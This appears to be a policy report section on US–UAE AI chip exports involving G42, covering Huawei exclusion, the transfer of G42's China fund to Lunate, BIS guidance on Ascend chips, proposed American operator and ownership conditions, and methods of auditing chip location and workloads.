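In February 2024 Xiao said that all of G42's investments in China were "already divested" and that it no longer needed a physical presence there, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024). G42 also said that its strategy since 2022 had been not to engage with Chinese companies, which is hard to reconcile with its opening a fund in Shanghai that year. In June 2024 Fortune still described G42 as selling its stakes in companies such as ByteDance and BGI Genomics.

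### The agreement with Microsoft

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 that gave it a minority stake and put its president, Brad Smith, on G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure to replace the infrastructure it was leaving behind. The companies also said they would support a $1 billion fund for developers.

They signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement alongside the investment. Despite the name, the parties are Microsoft and G42. Microsoft (2024) said that the companies had developed it in close consultation with both governments, and the text is not public. The following can be pieced together from Microsoft's statements:

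- Both companies must meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer and data protection.
- The same applies to responsible AI and to "know your customer" checks, which establish who is buying a service and why.
- A joint compliance committee meets every quarter, and the two teams review progress every week.
- Both governments support and oversee the work.

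Microsoft (2025) added that it had consulted members of Congress from both parties while drafting the agreement and had changed it in response. It said its work on security conditions had helped it obtain chip licences for the UAE from the Biden administration, when few other companies had them.

None of these statements mentions Huawei or China, or explains what would happen after a breach. If the governments are not parties to the agreement, they probably cannot sue to enforce it, although American officials can refuse chip licences. That leaves Microsoft as the main enforcer. It has a strong reason to keep Huawei out, because it gained a large cloud customer when G42 dropped its old systems, but much less reason to report a failing at a company that it partly owns and sells to.

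In *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*, Lim (2024) reports that Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, called the partnership a "positive development" because it offered an alternative to Huawei. Chhabra said Washington wanted "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries where it had a strong military or economic presence. That goal is a reason to displace Huawei even from buildings that contain no controlled American chips.

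### The China fund and Lunate

In July 2024, five months after Xiao said G42 had sold all its Chinese investments, Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) reported that the Abu Dhabi investment company Lunate had taken over management of 42XFund. The fund still held stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com.

Lunate belongs to International Holding Company (IHC), a conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. Royal Group, which owns G42, also owns most of IHC. 42XFund had therefore moved from one of the sheikh's businesses to another. Global SWF's *World City Ranking (SWF)* (2024), a study of Abu Dhabi's state and royal investors, lists the fund among Lunate's high-profile investments, alongside a stake in oil pipelines and a Dubai office tower.

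It isn't clear that the transfer broke a promise. Bloomberg's sources described G42's understanding with the Biden administration as secret, and Bloomberg could not establish what G42 had agreed to do with its Chinese assets. The transfer may have fulfilled a promise to stop holding Chinese investments, but it did not reduce Sheikh Tahnoon's financial interest in China, if that was what American officials wanted.

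In 2025 Lunate was considering an investment of up to $1 billion in MGX, according to The Circuit's *Lunate aims at AI + Aramco mulls asset sale*. If the investment had gone ahead, Lunate, the manager of G42's former China fund, would have become a part-owner of a company whose licence applications BIS has promised to favour. The July rule would not have required anyone to tell BIS.

### Chinese ties outside G42

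The same question arises with Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. EnterpriseAM reported in October 2026 that the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) and Mubadala still invest in China. Sheikh Tahnoon has chaired ADIA since 2023, and Mubadala owned a stake in G42 when Xiao announced the break. Any promise that bound everyone who owns or controls G42 would therefore have covered both funds, which are among the largest in the world.

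Gulf and Chinese investors are also forming new ties. In August 2025, BlueFive Capital, an Abu Dhabi investment company, and the private equity arm of China International Capital Corporation announced plans for a fund to help Chinese companies expand in the Middle East, according to Bloomberg's *BlueFive, CICC Capital Plan Fund for Chinese Firms Eying Mideast* (2025). Technology is one of its intended sectors.

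Huawei remains a large supplier in the Gulf. Huawei and two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent, have built data centres or supplied telecoms networks and software in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain. The Week reported in June 2026 that existing Chinese systems were still operating, and judged the region's shift towards American partners fragile for that reason.

Huawei Cloud has operated in Saudi Arabia since September 2023. A company event in Riyadh drew more than 150 partners, including Saudi technology companies that resell its services, according to Bahrain This Week's *Huawei Cloud's Rapidly Expanding Partner Ecosystem Accelerates Digital Transformation in Saudi Arabia*. Humain's policy on Chinese equipment covers only Humain, and a wider Saudi exclusion would meet opposition from these resellers, which earn money from Huawei. G42, a single company with one controlling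 owner, did not face such opposition.

Huawei is now trying to sell the Gulf the most sensitive product, AI computing systems. Gulf News' *Beyond chatbots* reports that the company plans to show its systems at GITEX, the Dubai technology fair, and to hold a customer forum on 8 December 2026. The systems include the Atlas SuperPoD, which links large numbers of Huawei's Ascend AI chips to work as one machine.

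### The guidance on Ascend chips

American officials can also act against those sales without any Gulf government's agreement. On 13 May 2025, the day the Commerce Department said it would stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it also published BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). General Prohibition 10, a long-standing part of the EAR, forbids people to buy, use, finance, transport or service an item if they know that someone broke the export rules in connection with it.

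BIS reasons that Chinese companies probably design their advanced AI chips with American software, or have them made on equipment derived from American technology. The EAR therefore applies to the chips even when no American company is involved. Sending the design to the factory probably required a licence, as did sending the finished chips back. BIS concludes that unless it granted those licences, the chips exist because of a violation, and anyone who uses them may be committing another.

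The guidance names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D only as examples. The presumption covers any chip above the technical threshold for American export controls if its developer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. Losing export privileges would worry a Gulf company most if it expects to keep buying from Nvidia. BIS exempts people who obtain a chip only to test it.

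*Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explains that publishing the guidance made it hard for anyone to plead ignorance. A violation of General Prohibition 10 requires knowledge, which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS had announced that probability publicly. BIS had done the same in 2022, when it published a list of aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent breach of American rules, which put anyone who serviced them at risk.

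Lichtenbaum, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, is less sure how far BIS can take this. Officials have told industry groups that supplying any part for a server that will contain an Ascend chip, or updating software that supports the chip, would raise a problem. Lichtenbaum thinks the legal basis for this is unclear, because a company that sells a cooling fan or a software update is arguably not using or servicing the chip itself.

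The threat still gives American suppliers a reason to check which chips their customers have. Lichtenbaum suggests that they find out whether customers have Chinese AI chips and obtain written confirmation that the chips comply with American rules. An American software supplier might therefore question a Saudi company about its Atlas system before BIS does.

The guidance covers powerful AI chips and the servers that contain them, but not ordinary Huawei switches, storage and cloud services that run on less powerful processors. It has not stopped Huawei from offering Ascend chips abroad. Stan (2026) reported in August 2026, in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, that Huawei had bid to export 2,008 of them to Egypt. The State Department responded by assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, which suggests that American officials do not expect the legal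 threat to be enough on its own.

BIS published a companion policy on customers the same day. It warned that exporters might need a licence to supply data centres that train AI models for companies headquartered in China, according to Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. The November 2026 rule on remote access has since added a numerical threshold to that warning.

### Does a sister company defeat the purpose?

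Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee think G42's break with China was partly for show. Their partisan report on the Trump family's business with Abu Dhabi, *American National Security for Sale*, argues that G42 tried to obscure its ties to Beijing by moving its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm. It also repeats an allegation that technology from G42 helped China improve its missiles. On this view, Sheikh Tahnoon's loyalties are what matter, and moving a fund between his companies does not change them.

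A defender of the deal can reply that its purpose was to protect chips. The Nvidia servers are in G42's buildings, and keeping Huawei equipment and engineers out of them is safer, whoever owns the ByteDance shares. A minority stake in ByteDance also gives an Emirati investor a claim on a Chinese company, but gives ByteDance no rights in Abu Dhabi. Bloomberg put the sheikh's empire at $1.5 trillion in 2024, so even if 42XFund had invested its full $10 billion, that would have been less than 1 per cent of the total.

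The defence is more convincing about equipment than about people, because investments create working relationships. An executive who manages a stake in a Chinese technology company for one part of the group may be a colleague of the person who allocates G42's computing power. The transfer to Lunate is also evidence of how officials in Abu Dhabi interpret their promises. If they treat a change of manager as a divestment, American officials should expect them to interpret other terms just as literally.

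Binding the whole group would avoid the problem, but the UAE seems unlikely to agree. It would have to sell the Chinese investments of ADIA and probably Mubadala in exchange for chips that G42 can already get. A narrower clause might be more useful. It could require G42 to share no staff, data or computing power with any company that holds Chinese technology investments, and to report transfers of Chinese assets to other companies under the same owner. The reporting requirement would have been a small burden on G42 in 2024 and would have alerted American officials to Lunate before Bloomberg's report.

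### How a failed exclusion would show

A breach involving equipment should be easy to find if inspectors are allowed to look. They can start with an inventory of every device's manufacturer, serial number and location, and compare it with purchase records and the machines themselves. Spot checks alone are not very reliable. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 networked devices, including 20 old Huawei switches. An inspector who checks 300 devices at random has a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one of the switches, and has to check about 1,500 to raise the chance to 96 per cent.

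A network scan can check all 10,000 devices, using hardware addresses that usually identify the manufacturer, although it would miss a machine that was disconnected or disguised. Invoices are a second source of evidence, because Huawei equipment still in use needs spare parts and support, and payments for them would continue after the supposed removal date. Neither G42 nor Microsoft has published an inventory, so outsiders have to take the removal on trust.

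Ownership is harder to check. The financial regulator in Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, ADGM, keeps a public register of funds. ADGM's *Expansion Fund I LP* entry shows that G42 Asset Management set up the fund in August 2022 and that it left the register on 14 November 2023, 13 days before the New York Times article. The entry does not list the fund's investments or what became of them, so it cannot show whether this was the China fund under an earlier name. ADGM's *G42 Asset Management Limited* entry shows that the manager gave up its licence in August 2025. That is consistent with G42 having left fund management, but it does not show who holds the assets now.

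Company filings can also be misleading. In 2024 IHC disclosed that it had acquired a controlling stake in G42, but a spokesperson then told Bloomberg that the deal had never gone through. The Chinese companies' filings may be a better source, since listed companies usually have to name their largest shareholders. The news about Lunate came from unnamed people who spoke to a reporter.

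## Requiring American operators and American owners

Since G42 replaced Huawei's servers with American ones, the US government has taken two approaches to who should run them. In May 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, promised that American companies would operate the data centres. In July 2026 BIS gave G42 and its cloud company Core42 a deadline to become American companies themselves.

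### Who controls what in a data centre

A data centre involves six roles, and one company may fill several of them. The owner of the land and building controls the electricity, cooling and doors. It can stop every machine inside but cannot read a customer's files or start a training run without a password. The owner of the chips can sell them, move them to another building or borrow against them. The operator holds the administrator accounts, installs software, sees the alarms and creates or blocks users, so it is best placed to notice misuse and stop it within minutes.

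A cloud provider sells processing power in portions and keeps records of who bought it. The operator is often the cloud provider as well, but it can also run machines for another cloud company without dealing with that company's customers. A tenant takes a large block of capacity, often for years, and decides what to run on it. Each of these companies may have a parent that appoints directors and can overrule managers, though the parent's decisions may take weeks to take effect in a server room.

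More than one government has legal authority over these companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two principles of international law. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over what happens on its own soil, so Emirati law applies to everyone in an Abu Dhabi server hall. Under the nationality principle, a state also has authority over its own citizens and companies abroad, so American law applies to Oracle there. For example, the American CLOUD Act of 2018 obliges companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to hand over customer information for a criminal investigation even if they hold it outside the United States, as Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* explains. China has similar laws. American officials also have authority over the chips under the export rules, because a controlled chip remains subject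 to the EAR whoever owns it.

Legal authority over an operator does not guarantee control of the chips it runs. If American officials ordered an American operator in Abu Dhabi to lock out a customer, its engineers could do so from the United States in a few minutes. But an Abu Dhabi court could then order the operator's local staff to restore the account, and they might well obey because they live there. The owner of the building could also seize the machines, wipe them and install its own software. It would then have working chips, but it could expect no more deliveries.

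### Stargate UAE, role by role

The partners' joint announcement of 22 May 2025 is the most explicit public statement about the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus. SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025) names G42 as the builder and OpenAI and Oracle as the operators. Other details are available only in scattered remarks.

| Role | What it controls | Whose law applies, besides the UAE's | Who fills it at Stargate UAE |
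|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of land and building | Power, cooling, physical entry | Its home country's, if foreign | G42 is the builder; formal title not public |
| Owner of the chips | Sale, relocation, borrowing | Its home country's, and US export rules | Not public; G42 probably owns some |
| Operator | Administrator accounts, software, users | Its home country's | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Cloud provider | Customer contracts and records | Its home country's | Not public; Oracle is the obvious candidate |
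| Tenant | The work that the chips do | Its home country's | OpenAI; any others not public |
| Parent company | Directors and budgets | Its home country's | Royal Group for G42 |

The largest gap is who owns the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42, and in January 2026 Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts of Stargate online, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). That suggests G42 owns at least part of what OpenAI and Oracle will run. But the approval covered 35,000 chips, which would fill about 100 megawatts by the estimate in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Either G42, under a later permission, or an American company, on its own account, would have to supply the chips for the second of the two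 100-megawatt buildings.

The division of work between OpenAI and Oracle is also unclear. Oracle runs data centres for other companies, while OpenAI mainly develops models and needs computing power. G42's announcement of the November approval, in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, described a cluster that G42 was building "for OpenAI" with Oracle and others, which makes OpenAI look more like a customer. In August 2026 an executive of Khazna, G42's data centre builder, told Khaleej Times about handing over capacity to "end-user customers" without naming them. None of the partners has said who will employ the technicians or hold the top-level passwords, and they have not named an operator for the other four gigawatts.

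An American model does not imply an American operator either. In November 2026 Adnoc, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, agreed to use OpenAI's technology across its business. The National's *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (2026) reports that G42 signed through its subsidiary Inception42 and that the models will run on infrastructure in the UAE, but does not name the company that runs it. The agreement fits Lutnick's promise if that company is Oracle or Microsoft, but if it is Core42, an Emirati company is running an American model for an Emirati state customer.

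### What became of the operator requirement

Lutnick's promise extended to "American-managed cloud services throughout the region", according to the US Department of Commerce announcement. In June 2025 he told senators that allies could buy AI chips if an approved American company ran the data centre and an approved American company provided the cloud.

That testimony implied a list of approved operators. The closest published equivalent is the table of eight American companies in the July 2026 rule, but it lists companies that may receive chips. BIS did not assess whether they are fit to run somebody else's data centre, and one of them, Apple, does not rent out servers.

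The other early limit was a ratio. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported a draft deal for more than a million advanced Nvidia chips, of which G42 would get a fifth and American companies the rest. Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia* (2025) summarises the report. Later accounts fit the ratio: TNW gives a ceiling of 500,000 chips a year, and Just Security reports that G42 had sought 100,000. (Stargate is also a fifth of the campus, as Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* notes, but that is a share of the electricity and has nothing to do with G42's share of the chips.)

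The ratio depends on what officials count. Suppose 100,000 chips arrive, 80,000 for American companies and 20,000 for G42. If Oracle then runs G42's 20,000 for OpenAI, Americans use all of them. If instead an American cloud company rents 30,000 of its own chips to G42's customers, half of the chips serve G42 or its customers. A count of purchases or ownership would show the same 80/20 split in both cases. For the split to limit Emirati use, officials would have to count hours of computing by customer, which requires the operators' records.

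The July 2026 rule kept neither limit, so G42 and Core42 may run the chips they receive without an American partner. According to an analysis in Just Security, G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions that the Commerce Department had attached to earlier shipments. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected commentary of this kind as "inaccurate" and argued that the change would strengthen AI security. G42 may well keep its earlier safeguards, and the American share of the campus may well be large, but both would depend on contracts and G42's own choices, because exporters shipping to G42 need not check either.

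### What 775 projects show about operators

Some researchers think operators deserve more attention than this. Richardson and colleagues, several of them at American policy institutes, set out to estimate how much of the world's computing power is within reach of its operator's home government.

In 2024 the researchers asked the AI search tool Perplexity a standard question about "sovereign compute" projects in each of 193 countries. When it found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They reviewed every entry by hand. The final list has 775 data centres, supercomputers and clouds in 123 countries, some running and some only planned, with $360 billion of recorded investment. It leaves out the United States, where American authority is clear. The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied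 money or hardware.

American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share of investment was 56 per cent. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5 per cent of all investment, most of it inside China, and almost none of the AI investment. Those operated by local companies accounted for 11 per cent. Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries with both American and Chinese operators.

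The researchers combined their result with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is on American soil. If investment is a fair guide to capacity, American operators run 48 per cent of the capacity abroad, and the United States would have some legal claim on about 76 per cent of the world total.

This figure is rough. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the investment. Among projects with a known operator, the American share was about 75 per cent, and using that share in the same calculation would give nearly 90 per cent. But the data probably omit Chinese projects, which would make the true figure lower. The 54 per cent also comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, which excludes smaller ones. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the announcement of the Abu Dhabi campus.

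Their main argument is that operators may be the second most far-reaching way for the United States to influence AI abroad, after export controls on chips. This ranking does not depend on a precise figure. Export controls reach further today, since every AI project in the data with known chips used American designs. But the controls depend on an American lead that may shrink, and they conflict with the wish to sell chips. An operator can also act on chips after they arrive, when export controls have lost most of their force.

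That makes operators more useful in the Gulf than the July rule suggests. American officials cannot recover a delivered chip, but an American operator can shut off its user's account. Richardson and colleagues add that the United States would probably have to negotiate its claims with the host country. The time to negotiate with the UAE was before it received its chips.

### How an operator requirement can fail

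The study defines an operator so broadly that a company that only sells cloud services at a site would qualify. Any condition requiring an American operator could have the same weakness. Oracle could sell the service under its own name while G42's technicians ran the machines, and both governments could truthfully call the site American-operated.

A drafter can make the requirement clearer by listing tasks instead of using the word "operate". The clause would name the company that holds the top-level administrator accounts, employs the people who enter the server halls, approves customers and keeps the access logs, with a copy outside the UAE. An inspector could then compare the list of accounts with the payroll. If most of the people with full access worked for G42, the American company would be the operator in name only.

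The clause also has to cover the operator's departure, which is possible in a war zone. Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE went offline in early March 2026 and were still offline in July, according to Just Security. If an American operator evacuated its staff, only local employees would remain with the machines. The contract could require a remote shutdown, which would protect the chips but cut off every hospital and ministry that uses them. It could instead require a handover to G42, which would keep services running but end American control.

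Operators also have interests of their own. OpenAI, which has been seeking money from Emirati funds, may be slow to report its host's mistakes.

### What it means to become an American company

An American operator at Stargate has no control over chips that G42 buys and runs elsewhere. The ownership clause could close that gap by making the people who run those chips employees of an American company. BIS has not given this or any other reason for the clause, and it has not defined the phrase "become U.S. companies," which has four plausible readings.

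Incorporation would be the easiest test to satisfy. G42 could set up a Delaware company and place the whole group beneath it, probably within weeks. The EAR offer some support for this test, since their definition of a "U.S. person" includes any company organised under American law. But Sheikh Tahnoon would still control the group, and American officials would gain little beyond a legal entity they could sue.

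Under another reading, the requirement concerns where G42 has its headquarters. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) paraphrases it as becoming "U.S.-headquartered", the term BIS uses for the eight American companies in the same rule. G42 would then have to move its senior managers, or at least its official head office, to the United States, but its controlling owner could stay in Abu Dhabi.

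BIS's test for Chinese buyers is stricter because it also counts the ultimate parent. G42 would fail that test even with an American head office as long as Royal Group remained its parent, so its Emirati owners would have to sell control to pass. BIS has also used a numerical threshold. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign company they owned by 50 per cent or more (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Expands End User Controls*, 2025), but it suspended that rule in November. The July rule does not show whether BIS would use either test here.

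The last possibility is to split the company. EnterpriseAM raises the idea of putting the most sensitive parts of G42 under American control with a separate board, while the rest stays Emirati. BIS lists G42 and Core42 separately, so a solution for only the cloud company, Core42, is conceivable, although BIS set the same condition for both.

Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) interprets the deadline as a choice, so G42 could also obtain further approval instead of becoming American. Officials may take 35 days to decide and reply, so G42 would need to apply by about 2 March 2027, and earlier to allow for publication.

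### The talks about a sale

The clause may reflect an Emirati offer rather than an American demand. In the months before the rule, Emirati officials had indicated that G42 planned to become an American company, mostly owned by American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. That favours the reading in which most of the shares change hands.

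On 4 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. Bloomberg did not name a buyer. TNW reported that nobody had made a final decision and that G42 declined to discuss confidential matters. G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake.

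TNW argues that ownership appeals to G42 because, unlike a licence, it would not need renewing. That is only partly right, because BIS can remove an American company from its list too.

A majority sale to American investors can also transfer less ownership and control than it seems to. Ignoring the existing American shareholders, suppose that American funds buy 51 per cent of G42 and that Abu Dhabi supplies 40 per cent of the money in those funds. Emirati investors would then hold 49 per cent directly and about 20 per cent through the funds, or 69 per cent of the economic interest. The American fund managers would cast most of the votes, but they would be voting on the affairs of one of their own large clients. A serious ownership condition would therefore cover who supplies the money, who votes and who appoints the chief executive.

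Abu Dhabi would give up a good deal if G42 became American-owned. G42 is its proof that a company outside the United States and China can matter in advanced AI. The company also sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, promising them control over their data and computing even though they don't own the technology. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would fatally undermine a pitch that amounts to "we are not subject to US laws". An American G42 would have to comply with American warrants for its customers' data, wherever it stored the data.

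The UAE has some bargaining power, because Microsoft and Silver Lake would both be worse off if G42 lost its chips, and Emirati funds have invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. EnterpriseAM suggests that the clause may be a bargaining position, which American officials could give up in return for investment or use to leave the arrangement if chips reached China. It also notes that the Trump administration has taken a stake in Intel and a "golden share" with special veto powers in US Steel. The administration might want something similar in G42.

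The presumption of approval that BIS adopted in November 2026 also means that refusal would have minor consequences. Needing individual licences would be a small penalty compared with losing a national champion. G42 may therefore prefer the least demanding structure that American officials will accept, or a renewal.

### How the United States contains foreign owners at home

The United States already has ways to let a foreigner own a sensitive company without running it. When a European group buys an American defence contractor, for example, the Defense Department's industrial security rules provide several solutions, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency chooses and supervises them.

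The strictest common arrangement for a foreign-owned company is a proxy agreement. The foreign owner hands its votes to a small group of American citizens, usually three, who hold security clearances and have no previous ties to the company or the owner. They run the company as an independent business. The owner still collects the profits and keeps a say in a few major decisions, such as a merger, a sale of most of the assets or a bankruptcy. The owner cannot direct daily business or see protected information.

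A special security agreement leaves the owner more influence. The owner may keep representatives on the board, but independent American directors with clearances must outnumber them, and a committee of cleared directors and managers controls access to sensitive work. The American subsidiary of the British arms manufacturer BAE Systems operates under such an agreement. Because the owner still takes part in decisions, the Defense Department may limit what information these companies can see.

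Either form could be used to ring-fence G42. The Emirati owners would keep their shares and profits, while cleared American directors would control a unit that held the Nvidia servers. Abu Dhabi would give up less than in a majority sale, and American officials would have vetted the people in charge, which a sale to an investment fund does not guarantee.

The comparison fails because the locations differ. A protected defence contractor has its factories and most of its staff in the United States, where inspectors can enter and courts can enforce the agreement. G42's servers are in a country whose national security adviser is also G42's chairman. A proxy holder in Virginia can dismiss a manager in Abu Dhabi but cannot stop the police there from entering a building. The proxy structure would also need an operating rule, such as control of the administrator accounts from the United States.

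### Operators against owners

American doubts about G42 have concerned both its loyalty and its competence. During the Biden administration, some Pentagon officials doubted that it would ever separate fully from China, according to Fortune's *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over a Million Leading Nvidia Chips* (2025). American owners might help with that, since they could replace managers and end relationships. A Just Security article critical of the July rule accepts that majority American ownership of G42 would give the US government more oversight.

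Changing the owners does much less for competence. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told The Wall Street Journal that being a great partner against Iran did not show that the UAE could keep a data centre secure. A change of shareholders would not show this either, because the same technicians would be working in the same buildings with the same passwords the day after the sale.

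American operators and American owners can guard against different risks. If a technician secretly created an account for a Chinese company, an American operator with full access to the logs could find and delete it that day. An American shareholder might read about it in a quarterly report, if the managers had noticed it. But if G42 decided to expand into a country that American officials distrust, using no chips from Stargate, the operator at Stargate would have no say, while a controlling owner of G42 could block the expansion.

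The operator condition is better than the ownership condition at keeping chips from unauthorised users, and it requires Abu Dhabi to give up less. Ownership adds a wider but slower influence over the company. The American negotiators dropped the operator condition from the rule for G42's own purchases and kept an undefined version of the ownership condition. That seems the wrong choice if security was their main aim, but it makes more sense if they also wanted a share of the business.

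The deadline may still result in an operator requirement. If G42 lets its approval lapse and goes back to individual licences, BIS can attach conditions to them, and one could name the company that must hold the passwords.

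## Monitoring the chips and their users

An operator can lock out a customer who misuses the chips only if somebody notices the misuse. In a building that G42 runs, G42's own staff would probably be the ones to notice, so American officials want a way to check for themselves. They need to know that the chips are still where the exporter sent them, that only authorised people can touch them, that customers are who they claim to be, and that the work running on the chips is permitted. Location is by far the easiest of these to check, and nobody has fully worked out how to check what the chips are being used for.

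### Counting the chips

Inspectors can look for missing chips as they would for leftover Huawei equipment, by comparing the operator's inventory with the machines. A random sample is enough if the loss is large. If G42 has received all 35,000 of the Nvidia chips that the Commerce Department approved in November 2025, and 1 per cent of them (350) are missing, an inspector who checks 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap, because the chance that all 300 are in place is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The total number of chips hardly affects this result if the percentage missing is the same. At five minutes a chip, one person could do the work in 25 hours.

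The chance of detection falls quickly if the theft is smaller. If only 35 chips are missing, 300 checks find a missing chip 26 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance requires about 2,900 checks. The inspector also has to pick individual chips at random. Nvidia usually sells these chips in racks of 72, and a thief would probably take whole racks. An inspector who saved time by picking five of the 486 racks and counting everything in them would cover 360 chips. But if five racks were missing, the chance of picking one of them would be only about 5 per cent.

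Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, because people can otherwise move things before the inspectors arrive. With a week's warning, a company could borrow chips from another site to replace missing ones. An empty casing with a copied label would also pass a visual check, so the inspector has to switch the machine on and read the chip's own identifier.

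### Locating chips from a distance

A server can also check a chip's location without anyone visiting the site. In this check, called a ping, the server, at a known location, sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the exchange takes no more than two milliseconds, and nobody has copied the key, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server. An exchange between a server in Abu Dhabi and a chip in Shenzhen, some 6,000 kilometres away, would take at least 60 milliseconds.

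A fast reply to a ping is good evidence of where a chip is, but a slow one may only mean a busy network. Pings are also too imprecise to distinguish neighboring buildings in Abu Dhabi, so they would miss a transfer from G42 to an unlisted company across the city. A chip without power can't reply at all, so pings could not have distinguished the Amazon servers that the war knocked offline for months from unplugged servers being smuggled.

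Congress is close to making some kind of check compulsory. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, so that officials could tell whether anyone had diverted them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to the association but was more positive in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, who recalled that Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" but put nothing in writing.

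The bill is milder than that dispute suggests. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, days after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over Nvidia chips sent to China. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and the commerce secretary may waive parts of it. Under the definition Rehman quotes, "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would count as a mechanism. The Commerce Department would choose among the options, so the law might in practice lead to scheduled stocktakes rather than the chip tracking it is known for.

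The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed to go into the annual defence bill. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Once the bill was law, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

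### Who gets in and who rents

Guards, fingerprint readers and administrator passwords keep strangers away from the servers but do little against an employee with a valid badge. Operators therefore screen staff before hiring them, limit each person's access to what the job requires, and watch for unusual behaviour afterwards. Screening covers only a person's past, so it misses any approach a foreign government makes after the background check.

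Tenants are harder to check because they may never enter the data centre. They can also answer every question in a "know your customer" check truthfully and still mislead, because an authorised customer may provide services to other people whom the cloud company cannot easily see. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) calls this "vicarious use".

The 300 random checks would not detect resold computing time. Suppose a Dubai company rents 350 of the 35,000 chips and resells the time to a company in Shenzhen. The same 1 per cent of the computing power has been diverted, but an inspector could check all 35,000 chips and correctly report that none was missing.

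The inspector could use the same method on remote users by sampling customers instead of chips, but a disguised customer is much harder to recognise than an empty slot. Suppose a cloud provider has thousands of customers, 1 per cent of them are fronts, and a careful examination exposes a front one time in ten. Each check then has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a front, and 300 checks have only a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one. Better examinations would raise the odds, but they need ownership records from several countries, some of which do not publish them.

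### What the chips are doing

To bill their customers, cloud companies already record which chips each customer used and for how long, how much power the chips drew and how much data passed between them. These records cover much of what an investigator would want, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 methods of control, rates them as usable now. But each company sees only its own customers, so someone who splits a large job among three clouds looks small to each of them.

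Software can sort jobs by their pattern of power, network traffic and chip use. Ansari reports that such classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to hide it. But if only 100 of 10,000 jobs were forbidden training runs, a classifier that was wrong 5 per cent of the time in both directions would flag 95 of them along with 495 permitted jobs, so about five of every six alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested how well classifiers work against a customer who disguises a job. The tests also separated AI training from other computing, whereas nearly all the work in an AI data centre is AI. Officials monitoring such a centre want to distinguish training a new model from everyday use of an existing one, and then to know whose model it is.

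Electricity use is a cruder guide. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the load in a 200-megawatt data centre. Training the largest current models would be much easier to see, but a power meter cannot distinguish it from a climate simulation.

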